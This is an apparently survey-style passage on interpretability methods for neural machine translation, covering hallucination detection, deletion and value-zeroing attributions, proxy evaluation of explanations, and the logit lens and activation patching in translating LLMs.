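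The AUC in the table is the chance that a detector ranks a random hallucination as more suspicious than a random translation that isn't one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Precision is the percentage of flagged translations that are hallucinations when the detector is set to catch 90% of hallucinations.

| Detector | All hallucinations, AUC | Precision | Fully detached only, AUC | Precision |
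|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 0.830 | 13.9% | 0.935 | 31.0% |
| Source share (ALTI+) | 0.849 | 12.5% | 0.987 | 67.4% |
| COMET-QE | 0.702 | 14.2% | 0.661 | 6.0% |
| LASER | 0.794 | 14.4% | 0.912 | 20.8% |
| LaBSE | 0.917 | 25.9% | 0.985 | 70.3% |
| XNLI | 0.909 | 24.1% | 0.987 | 60.4% |

At detecting translations with no connection to the source, the source share had twice the precision of log-probability and nearly matched the best external tool. At detecting hallucinations in general, its precision was 12.5%, barely better than the 9.5% from flagging every translation.

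Dale and colleagues attribute the difference to averaging. If 15 words of a translation have a source share of 60% and five invented words have 20%, the average is still 50%, which may look normal. The precision figures would be lower in everyday use, because earlier detectors had already flagged the translations in this set as suspicious.

The source share can also help choose a replacement for a hallucinated translation. Dale and colleagues generated ten alternatives for each translation by running the model with random parts switched off, then kept the one with the highest source share. In a human evaluation of 200 sentences, this cut the rate of hallucinations by a factor of 2.5 to 3, about as much as choosing with COMET-QE. It helped less with other errors. It also slightly lowered the automatic quality score of translations that were already correct, so a higher source share doesn't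 mean a better translation when the alternatives are all reasonable.

### Results for 18 translation directions

The advantage over log-probability didn't hold up across more languages. *HalOmi* covers 18 translation directions, with 144 to 197 annotated translations in each. It includes natural translations and others that the researchers induced by multiplying the output of every cross-attention layer by 0.3. The table gives the percentage of pairs of translations that each detector put in the right order of severity, averaged over the directions, where guessing would give 50%.

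| Detector | Natural hallucinations | Induced hallucinations | Natural omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 79% | 72% | 56% |
| Source share (ALTI+) | 74% | 83% | 48% |
| Average use of each source word (ALTI+) | 58% | 69% | 77% |
| Unusual attention | 53% | 61% | 70% |
| LaBSE | 78% | 82% | 64% |

The source share beats log-probability only on the induced hallucinations, as expected, since weakening cross-attention directly reduces what the source contributes. Many of the natural hallucinations evidently still have a normal source share. The attention detector of Guerreiro and colleagues did worst on the natural hallucinations. Dale and colleagues had roughly reproduced its good results on the original German-to-English data, so the failure probably comes from the change of model and languages.

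The source share remained competitive for languages with little training data. XNLI fell close to chance on these languages, presumably because it was trained on little text in them, while the translation model had at least been trained to translate them. The best detector overall was BLASER 2.0-QE, an external tool that covers many languages.

Omissions are the opposite problem, and the total source share doesn't help detect them, because the source can contribute 70% to the choice of every word even when the model ignores half the source sentence. The contribution of each source word to the translation was the best detector of natural omissions.

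The source share detected individual hallucinated words better than log-probability did, and combining the two worked better still. But the source share also tends to be low at the end of words that the model splits into pieces, such as *Burtone*, even when they are correct.

One of the Spanish examples shows that a normal source share doesn't guarantee a correct translation. The model translated "Bye," as *Hasta luego, amigo*, adding a friend whom the source doesn't mention. The average source share was 0.58, the same as for *Dios mío*, a correct translation of "Jeez". The share measures how much the model relied on the source, but not whether it interpreted the source correctly. A model that translates "bank" as "riverbank" in a text about money is also relying on the source.

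### When hallucinations draw on the source

In *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) used the same propagation rules as Voita and colleagues and found that the source share was about 0.1 higher in hallucinations than in good translations. To produce the hallucinations, they made small changes to English sentences, such as misspelling words or inserting a token at the start, and collected 2,200 cases in which the Chinese translation became unrelated to the source. In one case, after a few typos, a sentence about Republicans living abroad was translated as a statement about administrators' right to delete comments.

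The hallucinations differed from normal translations in that source relevance stayed on a few tokens, often near the beginning of the sentence, from one output word to the next. Normally, it moves along the source sentence as the model translates.

Xu and colleagues measured this lack of movement by comparing the source contributions of neighbouring stretches of the translation. They gave the result, along with the contributions of the first and last source tokens, to a classifier with fewer than 400 parameters. On unaltered sentences labelled by annotators, it reached an AUC of 0.914 for German to English and 0.965 for English to Chinese. With attention weights instead of source contributions, the same classifier reached only 0.701 and 0.686. Removing the measure of movement from the contribution-based classifier lowered its AUC to 0.766 and 0.800, while removing the contributions of individual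 tokens hardly changed it.

This success doesn't show whether natural hallucinations have low or high source shares, because the classifier never received the total share. Xu and colleagues altered the source, whereas Voita and colleagues altered the prefix, which may explain why their results point in opposite directions. The evidence for the pattern of fixed, concentrated use is more consistent. In 2026, Onyshchuk and colleagues found this pattern in attention weights, which were more concentrated in hallucinations (0.296 against 0.249 on their scale) and changed less from step to step (0.082 against 0.124).

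The total share may still be useful for predicting particular failures. *Analyzing Context Contributions in LLM-based Machine Translation* (2024) found that a low source share was especially good at predicting one kind of hallucination, in which a large language model copies an example translation from its instructions.

Other recent detectors directly compare the meaning of the source and the translation. *Fact over Fiction* (2026) describes one for Sinhala-to-English translation with an AUC of 0.972, compared with 0.880 for log-probability. Its performance fell to chance when the researchers removed the source or swapped in the wrong one, so it depends on the relation between source and translation. However, many of the errors were artificial, and a version given only the English still reached 0.850. *HalOmi* gives good reason to doubt that results on artificial errors carry over to natural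 ones.

### When the prefix carries the source's influence

The source can affect the choice of *gentlemen* indirectly, even when its share for that word is low. The model wrote *ladies* because the German speaker greeted the ladies present, and *ladies* then made *gentlemen* likely. The shares are calculated with the prefix held fixed, so they include the effect of *ladies* on *gentlemen* as part of the prefix's share but omit the effect of the source on *ladies*.

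Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, gives the example of a language model that translates "The dog is black" as *Le chien est noir*. If the translation so far can receive credit for *noir*, most of the credit goes to *Le chien est*, which makes an adjective likely. If only the prompt can receive credit, most goes to "black". Both attributions are correct answers to different questions. Nguyen calls it the "self-attribution fallacy" to read the first as proof that the prompt didn't matter.

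The distinction affects how a developer would fix an error. If an invented word has a low source share, the developer might look at how the model continues its own text. But the error may have started several words earlier, when the model misread a source word. To check, the developer has to find the first wrong word and compute its shares too.

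## Which method best predicts what the model will do?

Attention, gradients and relevance propagation often identify different words as the reason for the same translation decision. Alignment error rate (AER) can't show which method is right about the model, because it compares them with human judgement. Some researchers therefore evaluate an explanation by how well it can be used to predict what the model does. They either change the input and check whether the output changes as the explanation implies, or give the explanation to a second model and check how well that model reproduces the first one's output.

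### The deletion test

The most direct way to find out whether a word mattered is to remove it and run the model again. Xintong Li, Guanlin Li and colleagues (2019), in *On the Word Alignment from Neural Machine Translation*, applied this idea to translation under the name "prediction difference". The score of an input word w for an output word y_t is the fall in probability:

score(w) = P(y_t | whole input) − P(y_t | input without w)

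The score ranges from −1 to 1. If removing *Hunger* lowers the probability of *am* from 0.9 to 0.3, *Hunger* scores 0.6. A negative score means the word made y_t less likely. The analyst can delete words from the target prefix as well as the source. The scores can differ between *votre* and *ton*.

The formula doesn't specify what "without w" means. Deleting the word would shorten the sentence and shift every later word, so Xintong Li and colleagues replaced it in position instead. One version substitutes random words, drawn according to their frequency in the training text, and averages the resulting probabilities. On a six-layer Chinese-to-English Transformer, this gave an AER of 44.9% with one random word and 41.7% with 50. The other version replaces the word's embedding with zeros, which takes a single run and gave 41.8%. The researchers suggest that this works because the model was trained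 with dropout, which randomly sets some of the network's numbers to zero. The resemblance is only partial, since dropout normally zeroes scattered entries rather than a whole embedding.

Deletion also takes fairly little compute. With forced decoding, one run gives the probabilities of all the output words, so a 20-word sentence with a 20-word translation needs about 40 extra runs.

Including the target prefix prevents some misleading explanations. One Chinese sentence translates as "Zheng He is a world famous navigator", and Chinese has no word for *a*. When Xintong Li and colleagues deleted only source words, the Chinese word for "navigator" scored highest for *a*. But deleting the English *is* had a larger effect on *a*. About 30% of the English words in their test sets depended more on a word in the prefix than on any source word. For those words, the AER of the source links was 63% for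 Chinese and 65% for German, compared with 33% and 34% for the rest.

The scores are also related to the model's mistakes. Under forced decoding from German, the model's first choice differed from the reference for 36% of the words that deletion linked to the wrong source word, and for 24% of those it linked correctly. Xintong Li and colleagues conclude that wrong links lead to wrong translations, but a low probability for the reference word could cause both. When that probability is almost zero, deleting a source word can't lower it much, so the ranking of source words is close to arbitrary.

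### Value zeroing

Deleting a word removes its contribution and also changes the attention weights on the remaining words. Suppose an attention head gives *Hunger* a weight of 0.8 and *habe* 0.2. If *Hunger* is deleted, the softmax gives *habe* the full weight of 1, five times what it had. The change in the output then reflects both the loss of *Hunger* and the larger weight on *habe*. Replacing the word's embedding with zeros has a similar effect, because it changes the word's key and so shifts all the weights.

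Mohebbi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, designed value zeroing to avoid this. They set a token's value vector to zero in every head of a layer but leave the queries and keys alone, so the attention weights stay the same. In the example, *habe* still has 0.2, and the 0.8 for *Hunger* now multiplies a vector of zeros. They compute the rest of the layer, including its feed-forward network, and measure how much the output vector at position i has changed direction:

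C_ij = 1 − cos(output at i with token j zeroed, original output at i)

A score of 0 means that zeroing token j did not change the direction. If a full stop receives most of the attention but has a value vector close to zero, zeroing that vector changes almost nothing, so the full stop gets a low score. Value zeroing therefore avoids the main problem with plain attention weights in a Transformer.

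However, it measures the change in a hidden state, not in the probability of a word. It gives the same scores for *votre* and *ton*, and the scores have no sign.

Mohebbi and colleagues tested value zeroing on models that read text without translating it, such as BERT. In "The pictures of Martha ___ not disgust Anne", the model has to choose between *do* and *does*, and only *pictures* determines which is correct. Value zeroing gave these deciding words a larger share of the total score than the other layer-by-layer methods did, while raw attention did worse than random scores. The researchers then compared each method's ranking of words with the effect of blanking them out one at a time. Value zeroing had the highest rank correlation, at 0.26 before fine-tuning on the task and 0.31 after, compared with 0.11 and 0.16 for gradient times input. These correlations are low, so even value zeroing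 is a poor guide to the effect of blanking out a word.

Papi and colleagues blanked out parts of a recording and measured how much the probabilities changed across the whole vocabulary. This measure detects any effect on the prediction, but it doesn't show whether the word the model produced became more or less likely.

### Inputs the model has never seen

Deleting part of a sentence produces an input unlike anything in the training data. If the probability of an output word then falls, the model may have lost information it needed, or the unfamiliar input may have disrupted its prediction. Value zeroing carries the same risk inside the network, because later computation receives a mixture of value vectors that no real sentence would produce.

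Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, measured how much this matters for seven language models on classification tasks. They kept the 20% of tokens that attention or gradients ranked highest and either deleted the others or replaced them with tokens from other texts. Then they checked whether the kept tokens preserved the model's prediction better than 50 random selections of the same size. The win rate is the share of random selections that the explanation beats, so 50% is no better than chance.

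In a task that required Llama 3.2 to decide whether one sentence follows from another, attention had a win rate of 86% when tokens were deleted and 43% when they were substituted. Gradients had win rates of about 84% and 83%, so the choice between deletion and substitution changed which method ranked higher.

Gaps this large were rare. Switching methods changed whether attention met the researchers' threshold for positive evidence in 5 of 28 comparisons, and the median gap on short texts was 1.7 points. On long film reviews, substitution usually gave higher win rates, probably because a long review barely resembles a review after four fifths of it is deleted.

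Comparing an explanation with random selections matters as much as substituting words. Removing most of a text lowers almost any score, so even a poor explanation can look good. In 18 of 56 comparisons that used deletion, the explanation did worse than random tokens, mostly when it came from gradients. These experiments didn't involve translation, but they give a good reason to repeat a deletion test with words substituted instead of deleted, and with tokens selected at random.

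### Predicting a choice from two words

Jierui Li and colleagues got round the problem of unnatural inputs in 2020 by training a new model that only ever sees reduced inputs. (Three of them had also worked on the 2019 study that introduced the deletion test, so they were partly judging their own method.) The procedure has four steps:

1. The translation model reads a source sentence and the beginning of its reference translation, and the researchers record the next word that it considers most probable.
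2. An explanation method scores all the source and prefix words for that choice. The researchers keep only the top source word and the top prefix word, for example *Hunger* and *I* for the choice of *am*.
3. A second model, the proxy, learns from many such examples to predict the choice from the two words.
4. On new sentences, the researchers measure how much probability the proxy gives to the words that the translation model chose.

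The result is a perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average of log Q)

where Q is the probability that the proxy gives to the translation model's choice. If the proxy gives one choice a probability of 0.5 and another 0.125, the perplexity is 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. Lower is better. In principle, the researchers want the lowest perplexity that any proxy could reach, because a weak proxy would make every explanation look bad. In practice, they tried three kinds of network (feed-forward, recurrent and self-attention) and found that all three gave nearly the same figures.

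The table gives the perplexities for translation into English. The researchers trained the "small" translation models on 167,000 to 237,000 sentence pairs and the "large" ones on 4.5 to 40.8 million.

| Translation model | Deletion | Gradient norm | Attention | Gradient times embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, small Transformer | 5.5 | 10.7 | 13.8 | 119.5 |
| Chinese, small Transformer | 10.8 | 19.0 | 30.8 | 180.9 |
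| French, small Transformer | 4.6 | 8.7 | 12.1 | 155.4 |
| German, small recurrent | 6.5 | 7.8 | – | 154.9 |
| Chinese, small recurrent | 11.3 | 13.2 | – | 243.1 |
| French, small recurrent | 5.5 | 6.7 | – | 194.9 |
| German, large Transformer | 5.4 | 15.1 | 17.0 | 197.4 |
| Chinese, large Transformer | 7.7 | 16.5 | 27.3 | 263.5 |
| French, large Transformer | 4.1 | 11.8 | 41.1 | 163.7 |

The recurrent models have no result for attention because they have no attention weights over the target prefix, so attention can't be used to pick a prefix word.

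Deletion ranked first and gradient times embedding last in every row. A perplexity of 5.5 means that the right word typically gets a probability of about 18%, out of a vocabulary of 8,876, which is high for a prediction from only two input words. The gradient norm did almost as well as deletion in the recurrent models but much worse in the Transformers. This fits the evidence from word alignment that plain gradients are less reliable in Transformers.

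The ranking stayed the same when the researchers kept more than one word from each side, and when they explained the small German Transformer's own translations instead of forcing it to follow reference translations. It also held in at least 97% of random samples that each contained 1% of the Chinese test data.

To see what the proxy added, Jierui Li and colleagues also gave the top-ranked words to the original translation model with everything else masked. For the small German Transformer, the perplexity was 54 for deletion, 193 for the gradient norm, 197 for attention and 13,400 for gradient times embedding. Guessing evenly among all 8,876 words would give a perplexity of 8,876, so the model did worse than guessing with gradient times embedding, because it was confident about wrong words. On the large German and Chinese models, attention did better than the gradient norm in this test but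 worse with the proxies, so unnatural inputs can change which method does better in translation too.

### Why did gradient times embedding do so badly?

Ding and colleagues recommended combining gradient times embedding with SmoothGrad, which more than halved its AER in their German-to-English Transformer. Jierui Li and colleagues tested the plain dot product, without smoothing. Its AER in their Transformers was 73.5% to 79.2%, close to the 77.7% that Ding and colleagues found without smoothing. Because Jierui Li and colleagues give no perplexity for the smoothed version, we can infer little from the plain version's last place about the method that Ding and colleagues proposed.

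Noise in the Transformer's gradients can't be the whole reason, because the plain score also came last by a wide margin in the recurrent models. Yet in the LSTM of Ding and colleagues, its word links were only slightly worse than those from attention. The plain score may choose prefix words especially badly, which AER wouldn't show because it covers only source words. The study also has no ranking by random words, so it is unclear whether a perplexity of 119.5 is better or worse than chance.

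### What the perplexity rewards

For the large Chinese-to-English Transformer, perplexity and AER disagree about which method comes second.

| Method | Perplexity | AER |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 7.7 | 32.7% |
| Gradient norm | 16.5 | 49.3% |
| Attention | 27.3 | 42.1% |
| Gradient times embedding | 263.5 | 79.2% |

Jierui Li and colleagues regard this as natural, since AER reflects human judgement and perplexity reflects the model's behaviour. The two measures also cover different words. AER ignores the target prefix and skips output words that annotators left unlinked, but the proxy always receives a prefix word and must predict every output word. The gradient norm could therefore be worse than attention at finding the matching Chinese word and still have better perplexity because it chooses a more useful English word from the prefix.

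Deletion may succeed partly because its choices are more regular. On the German data, it produced 1.62 million distinct combinations of two input words and an output word, compared with 1.89 million for the gradient norm, 1.97 million for attention and 2.62 million for gradient times embedding. With fewer combinations, each one recurs more often and is easier for a proxy to learn.

But a method can be regular without being faithful to the model. For example, without using the network, a method could always pick *Haus* when the output is *house* because the two words often occur together in the training data. A proxy could then predict *house* from *Haus* very well, and the method would get a good score.

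The selected words can also reveal the output word to the proxy. If a sentence contains both *Haus* and *Garten* ("garden"), selecting *Haus* indicates which of the two the model is about to translate. Deletion scores and gradients depend on a particular output word, so the words they select can carry this information. The model computes attention weights before it chooses the output word, so the words selected by attention can't carry it to the same extent. The advantage this gives deletion and gradients is partly fair, because an explanation of a choice should depend on the choice. Still, perplexity measures how well the selected words identify the output, which is easier than showing that the model relied on them.

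### Giving the whole map to a student

In March 2026, Nourbakhsh and colleagues used a trained translation model (the teacher) to compute a complete attribution map for each pair of sentences, then fed the map to an untrained model (the student). They reasoned that if the map captures how source and translation are connected, it should help the student translate.

They computed the maps with Inseq, a library by Sarti and colleagues that applies gradient, attention and deletion methods to translation and language models in a few lines of code. Inseq can score both source and prefix words, explain a translation supplied by the analyst, and explain why a model favours one candidate word over another. In one example, a model translated "The teacher loses her job" into Dutch with *zijn* ("his"). The English *teacher* scored only 0.03 for that pronoun, while the Dutch *leraar* ("male teacher"),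 which the model had just written, scored 0.13. This suggested that the mistake began with the earlier noun. Sarti and colleagues then replaced *leraar* with the neutral *leerkracht* and found that the noun's score for the correct pronoun *haar* was 0.18 higher.

An analyst using the library still has to decide how to reduce each word's hundreds of gradient entries to one number. Nourbakhsh and colleagues used the length of the gradient vector, which is never negative.

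The comparison covered eight kinds of map, made with attention, value zeroing and six gradient-based methods. Two of the six were gradient times input and integrated gradients. Of the other four, saliency is the gradient norm, and gradient times activation works like gradient times embedding but uses the encoder's final vectors. DeepLIFT compares each unit's value with its value for a reference input, and GradientSHAP averages gradients at random points between reference inputs and noisy copies of the real one. The teachers were Marian, a family of models that each translate one language pair, and mBART, a larger multilingual model.

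The students had the same design as Marian and learned from 220,000 sentence pairs per language. For each output word, the researchers rescaled the map's scores so that the lowest became 0 and the highest 1. Before the softmax, they either added the map to the student's encoder self-attention scores, multiplied the two, averaged them, or replaced the self-attention scores with the map. Multiplying nearly always worked best. The table gives the BLEU scores for translation into English.

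| Map | German, Marian | French, Marian | Arabic, Marian | German, mBART | French, mBART | Arabic, mBART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 27.0 | 40.7 | 26.1 | 27.1 | 40.7 |
| Value zeroing | 45.8 | 54.1 | 68.7 | 51.4 | 63.0 | 74.4 |
| Attention | 45.8 | 55.8 | 66.4 | 39.0 | 59.7 | 73.4 |
| Gradient times activation | 37.7 | 42.1 | 57.5 | 32.2 | 42.9 | 59.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 35.4 | 40.1 | 54.2 | 28.8 | 37.5 | 53.5 |
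| DeepLIFT | 34.2 | 37.7 | 54.2 | 28.4 | 38.2 | 54.2 |
| Saliency | 33.8 | 37.9 | 54.2 | 28.4 | 38.0 | 54.5 |
| Gradient times input | 33.7 | 37.6 | 54.1 | 28.2 | 37.5 | 53.7 |
| GradientSHAP | 29.1 | 33.5 | 48.1 | 24.9 | 32.7 | 48.3 |

Attention and value zeroing were about equally good with Marian's maps. With mBART's, value zeroing was better for all three languages, because mBART's attention gave the last source token the most weight for every output word. Adding or averaging mBART's attention maps for German, or using them as replacements, made the student do slightly worse than with no map. Value zeroing still gave at least 14 points more than no map. The last source token probably has short value vectors, like the closing tokens in other Transformers, but the study didn't measure them.

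Random maps and nearly diagonal ones lowered BLEU by 2 to 4 points, so extra input alone doesn't explain the gains.

### Maps that contain the answer

A rise from 27 to 63 BLEU is far more than an explanation should produce. Nourbakhsh and colleagues computed the maps from the reference translation, including the maps the student received during testing. They call this an oracle setting and use the scores only to compare methods.

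A map can reveal a good deal about the reference without containing any of its words. It has one column per output word, which shows the length, and the positions of the high scores show the word order. It may also reveal word choices, because the teacher has already received the fifth word when it computes the attention weights for the sixth, so the sixth column partly depends on the fifth word. The random and diagonal maps don't control for this, because they contain little or no information about the reference. A better control would be a map from an ordinary alignment tool such as fast-align, which uses the reference but not the teacher.

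The researchers also repeated the experiment with the teacher's own translations in place of the references. This is closer to a test of faithfulness, because the student had to reproduce what the teacher wrote. For German, BLEU rose from 54.6 without a map to 75.4 with attention, 74.2 with value zeroing and 66.6 with saliency. The ranking was much the same as before, but the experiment still had the problem that each map came from the finished text the student was trying to write.

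Marian's maps rarely helped when put into cross-attention. This is surprising because cross-attention is the step that connects source and target positions. Multiplying by the German attention map left BLEU almost unchanged at 25.6, and using the map as a replacement lowered it to 15.7. For Arabic, multiplying by the attention map lowered BLEU by more than 14 points. The largest gain was 4.7 points, from integrated gradients for French.

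Nourbakhsh and colleagues suspect that the map's positions don't match those in the student's translation. The map's columns correspond to the words of the reference, but the student generates its own translation. If it uses one word more than the reference, every later column applies to the wrong word. The encoder finishes before the student generates any output, so it can use the whole map at once. But encoder self-attention connects source positions with each other, so the student isn't using the map there as a record of which source word produced which output word. This makes it harder to treat the gains as evidence that the map is a good explanation.

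### Why the rankings conflict

Both studies include attention and the gradient norm, but the gradient norm did better in 2020 and attention did better in 2026. In 2020, the gradient norm had a perplexity of 10.7 and attention 13.8 for the small German Transformer (lower is better). In 2026, the student reached 33.8 BLEU with the gradient norm and 45.8 with attention (higher is better). The two studies differ in their models and even more in their designs.

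The proxy of Jierui Li and colleagues receives two words, one of them from the target prefix, and predicts one choice. The student receives the whole source sentence plus a map with no scores for the prefix. Only the first study therefore gives a method credit for identifying the important prefix word, while the second gives more credit for showing how the two sentences correspond overall. Attention doesn't take the chosen word into account, but this is no longer a disadvantage in the second study because later columns of the map can reflect earlier words.

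The gradient scores in the 2026 study also have no signs. If multiplying a word's gradient by its embedding gives the entries 0.2 and −0.3, their sum is −0.1, but the study uses their length, 0.36, which looks like strong support. This probably explains why gradient times input and saliency gave almost identical results in most of the students, although the signed version of gradient times input did more than ten times worse than the gradient norm in 2020. The rescaling also removes information about how much a word depends on the source overall. *Gentlemen* may depend very little on the German source, but after rescaling its highest source score is 1, the same as for a word that depends entirely on the source.

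Some of attention's lead may come from the researchers' choice to compute most of the gradient maps at the input embeddings. When they used the encoder's last layer instead, the German student's score rose from 33.7 to 37.7 BLEU, closing about a third of the gap with attention.

The student may also do better with maps that resemble its own attention. To test this, Nourbakhsh and colleagues trained another small Transformer to reconstruct each kind of map from the two sentences, and counted how often it found the same top three source tokens for an output word. Across the eight methods, this rate correlated very strongly with the student's BLEU (0.88 to 0.97), and attention maps were the easiest to reconstruct. The researchers conclude that a student benefits from maps it can imitate. Noise could produce the same correlation, since a network can neither learn to reproduce a noisy map nor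 make use of one. Under either explanation, a faithful map with an unusual pattern would score badly.

The 2020 study is therefore more relevant to an analyst who wants to know why a model chose a particular word, and its results favour deletion. But neither study compares deletion with value zeroing. The 2020 study came before value zeroing, and the 2026 study left out deletion because it would have taken too much computation on so much text. Neither included SmoothGrad. With no direct comparison, the argument for deletion over value zeroing in translation depends on what the two methods measure.

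Both studies also average over thousands of sentences, and a method that does well on average can fail on a particular sentence. Maka and colleagues showed how this happens with gradients. They set the attention of three heads to values from 0.01 to 0.99 and computed the gradient at each value. The gradient rose and fell for single examples, and even changed sign, but it changed steadily in one direction when summed over many examples. Gradients could therefore identify heads that helped in general without being reliable for any one translation. To test a map for a single translated word, an analyst can delete the inputs it ranks highest and see whether the word's probability falls, then repeat the test by replacing those inputs with other words, to check that the gap itself didn't cause the fall.

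## What changes when a large language model does the translating?

Most of the experiments so far used encoder-decoder models built for translation, but many of the best systems are now large language models. Developers train these to predict the next word in text of all kinds, and most have only a decoder. The user puts an instruction and a source sentence into a prompt, and the model continues it with a translation.

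A deletion test works as before, but an attention map is harder to obtain, because a decoder-only model has no cross-attention.

### Cutting a source map out of self-attention

In a decoder-only model, the instruction, the source and the target prefix form one sequence. Each layer has a single self-attention step, in which each position can attend to itself and all earlier positions. To get a source-to-target map, the analyst has to find the positions of the source words and keep only the attention weights from target positions to those positions.

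The weights on the source words don't sum to one, because the head also gives weight to the instruction and the target prefix. Suppose the model is about to write *am*, and a head gives 0.12 to *Hunger*, 0.03 to *habe* and 0.85 to the rest of the prompt. Rescaling the source weights to sum to one gives *Hunger* 0.8 and *habe* 0.2, which makes the attention to *Hunger* look strong even though its original weight was only 0.12.

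Fuxa and Macháček (2026), in *AlignAtt4LLM*, measured these shares in a system that translates speech while the speaker is still talking. Google's Gemma-4 E4B drafts a translation of the unfinished transcript, and the system releases the draft up to the point where the heaviest source weight moves beyond the words the speaker has finished. For each language pair, the researchers picked the eight attention heads that best matched word links made by another language model, GPT-5-mini. Across 78 test prompts, even these heads placed only 17% of their attention on the source on average, with 81% on other parts of the prompt and 2% on the draft.

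The source weights were still useful for deciding when to release a word. With a delay of about two seconds, the system scored 28.8 BLEU from English to German, against 22.4 for the competition's baseline. It also beat the baseline for Italian but scored lower for Chinese (36.0 against 40.9). The baselines were separate systems, so these gaps don't show how much attention contributed.

Some of the 81% may have carried source information too. In this prompt the instruction comes after the source, so its hidden states can contain information about the source, as can those of the target prefix. The source positions contain less information than they would in an encoder. In *Ich habe Hunger*, an encoder can add information about *Hunger* to the vector for *habe*, but a decoder-only model can't because *Hunger* comes later.

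A shared softmax has the advantage of putting the attention weights on the source and the target prefix on the same scale. But a large weight can still multiply a value vector close to zero, and the weights are still the same for *votre* and *ton*.

### Reading a word from every layer

A language model turns its final hidden state into word scores by multiplying it by an output matrix U, which has one row for each vocabulary entry. Every layer adds something to the vector it receives without changing the vector's length, so an analyst can apply the same matrix to any earlier layer j:

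P_j(word t) = softmax(U h_j)_t

Here h_j is the hidden state after layer j. Researchers call this the logit lens because a logit is a score before the softmax. The lens shows which word the model would predict if it stopped at layer j.

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, used the logit lens to test whether Llama 2, a family of models from Meta, passes through English when it translates between two other languages. English made up 89.7% of the training text and Chinese 0.13%. Each prompt gave four words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth word for the model to translate, such as the French *fleur* ("flower"). The researchers chose Chinese words that are a single entry in the model's vocabulary and have a single-entry English equivalent, so that they could read the probability of each word directly at every layer. The 353 prompts had source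 words in French, German and Russian.

Models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters all showed the same pattern. Neither word had a noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The English word's probability then rose sharply and fell, and the Chinese word's probability overtook it near the end. The table gives details for the largest model, which has 80 layers.

| Layers | Spread of the predictions | More probable word | Token energy |
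|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | Almost even over the vocabulary (about 14 of 15 bits) | Neither | About 20% |
| 41–70 | Concentrated (1 to 2 bits) | English | About 20% |
| 71–80 | Concentrated | Chinese | Rises to 30% |

Token energy measures how closely a hidden state aligns with the rows of U, compared with how closely those rows align with one another. A low value means most of the state has no effect on the lens's scores.

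These results could mean that the model translates *fleur* into English and then translates the English word into Chinese. Wendler and colleagues prefer the explanation that the middle layers represent a concept that lies closer to English words than to Chinese ones. Suppose a state has two entries, one for the concept of a flower and one for the language, and the rows of U are (3, −1) for *flower* and (2, 1) for the Chinese word. A middle state of (1, 0) contains no information about language, but it scores *flower* at 3 and the Chinese word at 2. If later layers change the state to (1, 2), the scores become 1 and 4. The lens would show the English word in the middle layers and the Chinese word in the later ones, although the model never chose an English word.

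The low token energy in the middle layers fits this second reading, since it leaves room for information that is not about any particular word. It doesn't rule out the first, because a model could select *flower* and still store other information in the same state.

The detour may also depend on how the model splits words. When the model only had to repeat a word, English still came first in most languages, but the Chinese word rose alongside its English equivalent. All the Chinese words were single vocabulary entries, compared with 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian words. *Alignment without Transfer* (2026) found a related effect in models trained with a tokenizer (which splits text into pieces) meant to treat languages more fairly. The lens generally showed the final output word 0.2 to 2 layers earlier, and the change was especially large for translation involving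 Arabic.

Not every multilingual model leans towards English. *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) applied the lens to models recalling facts rather than translating. English dominated the middle-to-upper layers of Llama 2, but the same layers of BLOOM, which was trained on a more varied mix of languages, showed English, French, Spanish, German and others.

### Copying a hidden state from one run into another

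The lens shows which words a state resembles, but not what the rest of the network does with that state. Activation patching tests this by changing the state. The analyst runs the model on two prompts, copies a hidden state from one run (the donor) into the same layer of the other (the recipient), and lets the recipient run finish. If the output word changes, the copied state contained information the later layers use. The results can differ between candidate words, even though the state is the same for all of them. The model computed the copied state itself, but might never combine it with the rest of the recipient's prompt.

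Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, used patching to separate the concept from the output language in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. In one example, the task in the donor prompt is to translate the German word for "book" into Italian, and the task in the recipient prompt is to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. They copied the state at the last prompt position from donor to recipient, one layer at a time, for 200 pairs of prompts.

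| Layer of the copied state | Most probable output |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "Book" in Italian |

Up to layer 11, copying the state has no effect because later layers can still get both the language and the concept from the recipient's prompt. From layer 12, the copied state carries the donor's output language, but the concept still comes from the recipient. A few layers later, the state carries the donor's concept too. So when translating a word, the model determines the output language before the concept. This order may depend on the task, since Dumas and colleagues mention a study of factual recall that found the reverse.

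This result leaves open whether the concept has the same form in every language. The model could have a German version of "book" and convert it with a mechanism specific to German and Italian. To test this, Dumas and colleagues gave the model the same concept in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and averaged the hidden states at the end of the word. They then replaced the hidden state of the French word in a French-to-Chinese prompt with this average. If each language had its own version of the concept, the model shouldn't have been able to translate the average. But the correct Chinese word was more probable with the average than with a state from a single donor.

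Averaging over different prompts with the same two languages did not produce this gain, so removing noise can't be the whole explanation. The improvement also appeared in Llama 3, Mistral, Qwen 1.5, Aya 23 and the largest Llama 2 model.

This is strong evidence that the languages share a representation, at least for simple concepts, but it doesn't show whether that representation is English. If the model turned all five words into something like the English *book*, the five states would also be similar, and their average would work just as well.

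### Which attention heads carry the translation?

Researchers can patch a single attention head in the same way and see whether the right output word becomes more or less probable. Which heads seem important depends on how the two prompts differ.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models*, prompted the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to translate single words and replaced the name of the output language, such as Chinese, with "Nothing". Fewer than 5% of the attention heads changed the correct word's score by more than 1%, and most of these were in layers 12 to 20 or the last two layers. Language pairs with the same source or target language shared over 60% of their important heads. Disabling these heads sharply lowered English-to-Chinese accuracy, while disabling random heads changed it by no more than about 2%.

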